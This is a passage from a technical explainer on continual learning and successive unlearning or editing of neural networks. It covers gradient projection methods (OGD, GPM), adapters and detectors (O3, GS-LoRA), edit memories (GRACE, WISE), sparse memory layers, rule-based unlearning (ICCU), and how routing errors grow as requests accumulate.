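OGD removes the new gradient's overlap with a stored direction even when that overlap would help the old task. If the new gradient is $g=(1,2)$ and the stored direction is $(0.6,0.8)$, OGD reduces the gradient to $(-0.32,0.24)$, and the new loss falls only 3% as fast. GEM would leave $g$ unchanged if the stored direction were an old loss gradient, because the inner product is positive.

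After five tasks with shuffled digit images, accuracy on the first task was 79.5% with OGD, 64.5% with EWC and 60.6% with plain training. A version of GEM that needs less computation, because it uses a single average gradient for the old tasks, reached 85.5%.

The stored directions are accurate only near the old weights, and Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made OGD worse. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that OGD resists forgetting if the neural tangent kernel stays constant, meaning that the gradients of the predictions do not change during training. In practice they do change, and Bennani and colleagues found that this affects how well OGD works.

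Gradient projection memory (GPM), the method that Saha and colleagues introduced, protects the inputs to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the gradient for $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ depends on the error. Every row of the gradient is therefore a multiple of the input. At the end of a task, GPM runs a sample of examples through the network and collects the inputs to each layer. It finds the few directions that account for most of their total squared length, typically 95% or more, and stores them as the columns of a matrix $M$. During later tasks, it replaces each gradient $G$ with

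$$G-G\,MM^\top$$

If $(0.6,0.8)$ is the only protected direction, GPM again changes a gradient row of $(1,-2)$ to $(1.6,-1.2)$. An old input along $(0.6,0.8)$ then gives the same output however far the weights move, so GPM does not require small steps. Outputs can still change for inputs that the stored directions only partly cover.

On ten shuffled-digit tasks, GPM averaged 93.9% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for EWC, 83.4% for GEM and 82.6% for OGD. OGD had done better than EWC in its own paper, so the ranking depends on the experiment, and perhaps on how well each method was tuned. On the photographs, GPM scored 72.5% when told which task each image came from, and learning later tasks had no measurable effect on its accuracy on earlier ones. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that replay does better when the network isn't told the task and has to choose among all the classes.

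### Running out of directions

Projection preserves old skills at the expense of room for new ones. A layer of width $d$ has $d$ independent input directions. If each task adds $r$ new protected directions, the number left after $k$ tasks is

$$\max(0,\;d-kr)$$

If the layer has $m$ outputs, a new task can use at most $m(d-kr)$ of the original $md$ degrees of freedom. The table shows the free directions for a layer of width 1,000.

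| Tasks protected | 10 new directions per task | 50 new directions per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 500 |
| 20 | 800 | 0 |
| 50 | 500 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Learning slows even before every direction is protected. If the gradient has no preferred direction, projection keeps on average a share $1-kr/d$ of its squared length, so the loss on new data falls half as fast when half the directions are protected. Once all of them are protected, the projected gradient is zero and the layer cannot learn anything more, which retained accuracy alone would not reveal.

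Related tasks use up directions more slowly because they share many of them. Saha and colleagues also trained a network on five dissimilar image datasets in turn, and GPM had protected 78% of the gradient space by the end. At that rate, no unprotected directions would be left partway through the seventh dataset. Protecting directions that cover less of each task's input would leave more of them free, but in their tests it also increased forgetting.

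A projection amounts to an infinite penalty on weight changes in some directions and no penalty in the others. When a network has no spare capacity, a finite penalty allows some loss of accuracy on old tasks in order to learn new ones, while a projection gives the old tasks full priority.

### Restricting updates for deletion requests

A strict projection can stop a deletion from working. In the earlier contradictory example, the retained inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the request is to change the prediction for $(0.6,0.8)$. The retained inputs span the input space, so projection removes the whole gradient and the deletion has no effect. In practice, methods protect only some directions and allow small changes in the rest.

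Lee and colleagues tested four restrictions on the image generators that had collapsed after 12 successive deletions:

- An update-norm penalty discourages any movement away from the weights that the previous request left. It limits each update, but the total drift can still grow because the reference weights move with every request.
- Selective updating multiplies each weight by its gradient on the deletion loss and changes only the weights with the largest results. EWC, by contrast, looks for weights that matter to the old data.
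- Model merging applies each deletion separately to the original model, keeps the largest weight changes from each copy, and averages them.
- Concept-aware projection protects concepts similar to the deleted one. For a request to delete bears, a language model might suggest other animals. The method then removes from the gradient every component along those concepts' text representations. It applies this to the two matrices that feed the prompt into the image generator.

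Every restriction reduced the damage. Lee and colleagues tested retention on 12 styles and 8 objects that no request had mentioned, all of which the original model could draw with over 98% accuracy. Merging gave the best overall retention among the three methods that don't account for similarity between concepts. Under all three, whether styles or objects were deleted, the generator retained the other type better than the remaining concepts of the same type.

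Concept-aware projection was best at keeping concepts of the same kind as the deleted ones, but after object deletions it preserved styles slightly less well than merging or selective updating. Combining it with another restriction improved the results. When Lee and colleagues deleted celebrities from a second generator, SDXL, merging did better than projection, but the combination beat both. They recommend starting with projection and selective updating together.

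Averaging weights to merge models can also weaken a deletion. Lee and colleagues moved an image generator's weights gradually from the original values to those of a version that had lost one concept. The generator kept drawing the concept almost perfectly up to a threshold, then abruptly stopped. Averaging could therefore restore the whole concept if it leaves a model just short of this threshold.

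Simultaneous removal, which restarts from the original weights at each request, also avoids drift but takes more training. Handling six style requests as they arrived would take 5,600 steps, compared with 2,100 for unrestricted sequential updates.

### Null-space deletion in models that read images

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) used projection to make a model stop recognising certain people in photographs while keeping its written knowledge about them (*Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*). They froze the language model and trained a LoRA adapter on the part that processes images. The adapter's two matrices, $B$ and $A$, change the output for an input $x$ by $BAx$. They set the rows of $A$ to the directions that the retained images use least and trained only $B$. For a typical retained image, $Ax$ is close to zero, so the output barely changes. AlphaEdit,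 the editor that protects existing facts, uses the same principle.

The table shows accuracy on questions about images in one benchmark, in percent. MMUnlearner is an earlier method that selects which weights to change.

| Model and method | Deleted people | Retained people | Real-world images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B before deletion | 76.0 | 76.3 | 44.8 |
| MMUnlearner | 46.0 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
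| Null-space method | 44.2 | 74.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B before deletion | 62.0 | 71.8 | 48.0 |
| MMUnlearner | 41.8 | 56.6 | 34.5 |
| Null-space method | 40.4 | 63.3 | 36.1 |

The method kept almost all of LLaVA's accuracy on the retained images but lowered Qwen2-VL's by 8.5 points, so Qwen2-VL evidently still used the chosen directions to some extent when processing those images.

The projection accounts for only part of the result. On another benchmark, LLaVA's accuracy on retained people was 45.0% with updates restricted to the least-used directions, 43.6% with random directions and 43.2% with an ordinary adapter. All three versions also trained the model to preserve its internal states and answers for retained images. Using the least-used directions also improved deletion, lowering accuracy on the deleted people to 29.6%, compared with about 32% for the other two.

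Wang and colleagues kept $A$ fixed and continued training $B$ for five successive requests. Retained accuracy still declined, but more slowly than with the competing methods. Because $A$ is fixed, all the deletions share the same directions instead of using up more with each request. A later deletion could alter an earlier one as a result, although the earlier deletions mostly held in this test.

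### Storage and task boundaries

These methods differ greatly in what a developer has to keep between updates, and most require knowing when one task ends and the next begins.

| Method | What it stores besides the current model | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, one combined penalty | Two numbers per weight | When each task ends |
| EWC, separate penalties | Two numbers per weight for every task | When each task ends |
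| Increasing penalty | The previous weights | The total number of updates |
| GEM | Old examples | Which task each example belongs to |
| OGD | One number per weight for every protected direction | When each task ends |
| GPM | Protected input directions for each layer | When each task ends |
| Update-norm penalty | The previous weights | When each request starts |
| Selective updating | A list of the weights it may change | When each request starts |
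| Model merging | The original weights and the changes for every deletion | Which changes belong to which request |
| Concept-aware projection | Text representations of similar concepts | What to delete and what resembles it |
| Null-space method | The fixed directions and examples to retain | Which data to retain |

OGD becomes impractical before GPM does because it needs more storage. Storing 200 directions for a model with 7 billion weights would take 1.4 trillion numbers, and *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls the storage prohibitive for deep networks. GPM needs at most $d^2$ numbers for a layer with $d$ inputs, however many tasks it protects. On the shuffled digits, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD.

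Task boundaries are hard to identify when the data change gradually and nothing marks the start of a new task. For the Atari games, Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a separate model to infer which game was being played, and giving the network the game's true identity helped only modestly. Edits and deletions arrive as distinct requests, so their boundaries are usually clear.

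## Storing updates apart from the original weights

Penalties and projections limit how far an update can move the old weights. Freezing those weights prevents an update from overwriting anything in them, but the developer then has to store the update somewhere else, such as in an extra network, an adapter, a table or a written rule. The model behaves exactly as before when none of these additions is active, so the problem becomes choosing which of them, if any, to use for each input.

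### Separate networks and adapters

*Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version of this idea, which adds a new network, called a column, for each task and freezes the earlier columns. The new column receives connections from the old ones, so it can use features they have already learned. Training it cannot affect the old tasks because the old columns are frozen and receive no connections from it.

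The drawback is that the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the added columns don't use their full capacity (*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, 2022). After 100 tasks, a model that started with 7 billion weights would have at least 700 billion. A later variant trains a new column for each task and then compresses it into a single shared network. This stops the growth, but the shared network changes with every task and can forget earlier ones.

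Adapters take up far less space than full copies of the model. A LoRA adapter for Llama 2 7B can have as few as 20 million weights, so about 340 of them take up as much space as the model itself. If every input came with a label showing which request it belonged to, the system could load the matching adapter and forget nothing, but ordinary questions have no such label, so the system has to choose an adapter some other way. SISA, which trains a separate model on each shard of the data, avoids this choice because all its models vote on every input.

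Another way to avoid choosing is to merge the adapters by adding all their changes to the original weights. This can fail when the inputs overlap, because the changes then make much the same correction more than once. In the earlier example with two weights, fitting a target of 0 for the input $(0.6,0.8)$ changed the original weights, $(1,0)$, by $(-0.36,-0.48)$. Suppose another request asks for 0 on the input $(0.8,0.6)$, which takes a change of $(-0.64,-0.48)$. Each change alone gives the requested prediction, but merging them gives the weights $(0,-0.96)$, which predict −0.77 and −0.58 for the two inputs. The prediction for the old input $(1,0)$ also falls from 1 to 0, although neither change alone would have taken it below 0.36.

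### Adapters for deletion requests

O3, which Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, designed for successive deletions, uses one shared adapter and a separate detector for each request. It needs no retained data. The adapter learns to answer questions about the forget set at random or with a reply such as "I don't know". If it adds $ABh$ to a layer's output for the input $h$, the loss for request $t$ includes the penalty

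$$\lambda\,\lVert A_{t-1}^\top A_t\rVert^2$$

which discourages the adapter from reusing the output directions of the previous request. In a test on classifying what users want, accuracy on the retained categories was 97% with the penalty and 22% without it.

Each detector is a small language model that O3 trains on the text of one request. For a new input, O3 compares the detector's internal states with those for the forget set and turns the similarity into a weight between 0 and 1. The largest weight from any detector, $w(x)$, sets the strength of the adapter:

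$$h'=Wh+w(x)\,ABh$$

When $w(x)$ is close to zero, the model answers almost as it did before any deletion.

After O3 processed three deletion requests on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, accuracy on the latest forget set was 15.5%, compared with 85.3% before deletion. Accuracy on the retained authors fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. The closest competing method, unlike O3, used retained data. It ended at 17.4% on the forget set and 82.3% on the retained authors, and lost 12 percentage points on questions about real authors. O3 was less thorough on the classification test, where the model still got 41% of the deleted examples right after three requests.

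O3 loads only the latest version of the adapter. If the penalty worked perfectly, that version would no longer use the directions learned for the previous request. Earlier deletions may survive because the adapter learns much the same evasive behaviour for every request, while the detectors record when to use it.

GS-LoRA, a 2024 method for image classifiers, puts an adapter in every feed-forward layer and applies them all to every image, without a detector. A penalty on the size of each adapter pushes some adapters entirely to zero, which leaves their layers unchanged. The method's forgetting loss is $\max(0,\,c-L_f)$, where $L_f$ is the loss on the deleted images and $c$ is a chosen limit. This term stops raising $L_f$ once it reaches $c$, whereas plain gradient ascent would keep raising it.

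In *Forgetting Knowledge Localization and Isolation for Continual Forgetting of Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced a successor to GS-LoRA that adapts only the layers that respond most strongly to the deleted images relative to the retained ones. They tested both methods on a classifier of 100 people's faces, deleting 20 people at a time. With 80 people deleted, accuracy on the remaining 20 was 71.0% with GS-LoRA and 75.9% with the successor, compared with 72.7% for the original model. Both methods replay some retained images. The retrained model in this test scored only 14%, presumably for lack of training data, so it is hard to say what accuracy the two methods should have reached.

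### Codebooks and side memories for edits

An adapter is large for a single corrected fact. GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores edits in a codebook attached to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the layer's internal state for the edited question. The value is a replacement output, which gradient descent adjusts until the model gives the new answer. If the internal state for a later input falls within the radius of the nearest key, the layer outputs the stored value, and otherwise it works as before. When a new edit lands close to an old key, GRACE widens the old radius if the answers agree and shrinks it if they conflict.

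The radius determines which questions an edit affects. Suppose a rewording of the edited question is 1.5 from the key, and a question whose answer should stay the same is 1.2 from it. Any radius large enough to include the rewording also changes the other answer. GRACE usually keeps its radii small, so it rarely disturbs other answers but often misses rewordings.

WISE, from 2024, copies one of the model's feed-forward matrices and applies edits only to the copy, called a side memory. For each input, it measures how far the copy's output is from the original's and uses the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold. Training makes that difference large for edited questions and small for others. Because the edits are stored in a trained layer, they generalise better to rewordings than edits stored in a list. But they share weights, so they can overwrite one another. To limit this, WISE trains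 groups of edits on different random subsets of the copy's weights and then merges them, or keeps several copies and chooses among them.

### Memory layers that change a few slots at a time

A memory layer has a large table of slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer finds the few keys that best match the model's internal state and combines their values. An update can change the values in a few slots and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

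Some slots serve many purposes, such as grammar, so changing every slot that a new fact uses would still cause forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. It scores slot $i$ by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the new batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $b(i)$ is how many of those batches read it. Suppose a general-purpose slot accounts for 1% of the new reads and appears in 999 of 1,000 ordinary batches. Another slot accounts for only 0.2% of the new reads but appears in 9 ordinary batches. The rarer slot's score is about 900 times higher. Only the top-scoring slots change.

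Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts one at a time to models with about 1.3 billion weights. One method, sparse memory, changed 500 of a model's million memory slots in each update. The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, and scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well. Part of the gap arose because sparse memory used plain gradient descent while the other methods used Adam, but Lin and colleagues report that sparse memory still caused less forgetting when every method used Adam.

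The slots can still run out. If every update changed 500 slots at random, 1,000 later updates would rewrite 39% of the slots that hold an earlier fact, and 5,000 would rewrite 92%. The scoring rule doesn't choose slots at random, and related facts probably share more of them than random choice would produce. But a fact may survive the loss of some of its slots, since 25 were enough for the model to answer some of the questions.

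Most released models have no memory layers, and adding them can damage a model before the first update. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) replaced some feed-forward layers of a small Qwen model with memory layers, then had to train the new layers on general conversations to restore the model's abilities. A follow-up, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), compared this replacement with adding memory beside the existing layers. The table shows accuracy after training on four-option medical exam questions.

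| Method | Medical questions | General trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Memory in place of layers | 35.4% | 17.9% |
| Memory beside the layers | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% |

Adding memory beside the original layers caused almost no forgetting, but it improved results on medical questions only about half as much as LoRA did. It also made the model about 10% larger. The smaller improvement probably doesn't explain the whole difference in forgetting, because for each percentage point gained on the medical questions, the model lost 0.2 points on trivia with added memory and 1.4 with LoRA.

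### Interference inside the memory

In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) compared three ways of training a model on seven tasks in sequence: updating only its memory table, training one adapter throughout, and merging a new adapter into the weights after each task. The tasks taught word forms in seven languages, including Northern Sami and Navajo. The model was a recent Qwen with 125 billion weights and a built-in table of 320 million rows. It looks up rows by the last two or three tokens of the text, so when only the table is updated, an input whose rows have not changed gets exactly the same output as before.

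| What changes | Shift in internal states for maths, after task 1 | After task 7 | Final maths accuracy | Final accuracy on the seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 25% | 26% | 53% | 57% |
| One shared adapter | 46% | 97% | 25% | 66% |
| A new adapter merged each time | 45% | 64% | 73% | 69% |

The shift is the size of the change in the model's internal states relative to their original size. With the memory table, the shift levelled off after one task because later updates partly reversed the effects of earlier ones. The final squared shift was 15% of the sum of the squared shifts from each task. It would have been about 100% if the updates had moved the states in unrelated directions.

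The original model solved 55% of the maths problems, so the model with the memory table kept nearly all of that ability. Scores varied more with adapters, partly because the model did not always write its final answer in a form the scoring program could read.

The memory table did worse on the tasks themselves. It learned the hardest languages poorly, getting 13 of 64 Northern Sami words right immediately after training, compared with about 32 for the adapters. Its loss on earlier tasks rose as much as the shared adapter's and about twice as much as the merged adapters'. Each task shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier ones, including rows for the standard wording around every question. Wu suggests keeping the rows for that wording fixed, which would protect the general model just as well. The experiment covers one task order and one training run per method, so small differences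 mean little.

### Rules and facts outside the network

An update can also be stored as text. For new facts, the system can search a database and put the matching entry in the prompt. In the editing tests described earlier, a simple lookup like this did better than every editor that changed the weights. The method depends on the search finding the right entry, and Lin and colleagues doubt that it would work for skills such as coding, where it is unclear what to look up.

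In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) handle deletion requests by having a language model write refusal rules. Their method, in-context continual unlearning, groups the examples in a forget set by meaning and writes one rule for each group. It then discards the examples and keeps the rules and each group's centre, which is the average of the numerical representations of its examples. If a new question is farther than a set threshold from the nearest centre, the model answers normally. Otherwise, the language model reads the three nearest rules and judges whether any applies.

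With rules for hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, Llama 3 8B refused 93% to 97% of the questions on those subjects and 3% of general exam questions. The refusal rate on general questions rose to 27% without the distance check and to 5% without the rule check. On TOFU, the method also refused at least 94% of the forget-set questions when they were in Russian, while a classifier trained on the English questions caught no more than 20%.

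The order of the requests doesn't affect the final set of rules, and a developer can cancel a deletion by removing its rules. Privacy requests are more awkward because a rule against discussing someone may have to identify them.

### How routing errors grow with the number of requests

Suppose a system has one adapter per request, and each adapter's detector wrongly responds to 1% of unrelated inputs. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unrelated input sets off at least one of $n$ detectors is

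$$1-0.99^n$$

If each adapter's detector wrongly activates it on 1% of unrelated inputs, and these errors are independent, an unrelated input has about a 63% chance of activating at least one of 100 adapters. The developer could raise the thresholds to keep this chance at 1%, but the detectors would then miss more of the inputs they should catch. The table assumes that each detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for unrelated inputs and 4 for relevant ones.

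| Adapters | Unrelated inputs affected, at 1% per detector | Rate per detector that keeps the total at 1% | Relevant inputs missed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.003% | 49% |

In practice, the detectors' errors are not independent. If the same unusual inputs set off every detector, the total error rate stays at 1% however many adapters there are. Pan and Wang tested 20 successive requests, each to delete five fictitious authors. The model refused 2% of unrelated questions after the first request and 5% after the last, when there were 400 rules. If each request had added independent errors at a rate of 2%, the model would have refused 33%. The refusal rate for each earlier request changed by at most 2 percentage points.

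This is encouraging, but 20 requests is a short series. Adding a group can shorten the distance from a question to its nearest centre but never lengthen it, and the method never lowers its distance threshold. The share of questions that pass the distance check can therefore only grow, leaving more questions for the rule check to screen.

Errors are also more common for inputs that resemble the deleted data. Gao and colleagues measured how often O3's detector ranked a random deleted question as closer to the forget set than a random question that was not deleted. For one TOFU request, the rate was 99.1% when the second question was about world facts and 92.5% when it was about a retained fictitious author.

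Pan and Wang's comparison suggests that such errors can substantially reduce accuracy. After O3 handled the three hazardous subjects, Qwen3-14B's score on a general exam fell from 74.7% to 61.9%, while their own method kept it at about 73%. If O3's adapter caused the whole loss by reducing the model to guessing among the four options, it must have interfered with about a quarter of the exam. The exam includes biology and computer science, so many questions may have resembled the deleted ones.

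Detectors also take time to run. O3 passes every input through all of its detectors, each about a twentieth the size of Llama 2 7B. With 100 requests, running them could take about five times as much computation as reading the input with the main model.

### Deleted information in the original weights

Like other adapter methods, O3 leaves the deleted information in the original weights, and Pan and Wang acknowledge that their rules do too. These methods therefore protect that information only while the owner controls access to the weights.

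Users still have to trust the owner to keep the protection switched on. Gao and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs to show that each answer came from the system with its deletion components in place.

Pan and Wang argue that changing the weights often only suppresses knowledge too. The relearning experiments support this, since brief training on a few deleted examples restored much of what the model had seemed to forget.

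Storing updates separately allows complete deletion if the information was never in the original weights. If a company keeps a customer's data only in that customer's adapter or database entry, deleting the adapter or entry removes the data from the system. This stops working once the company merges the adapter into the shared model or uses the adapter's outputs to train another model.
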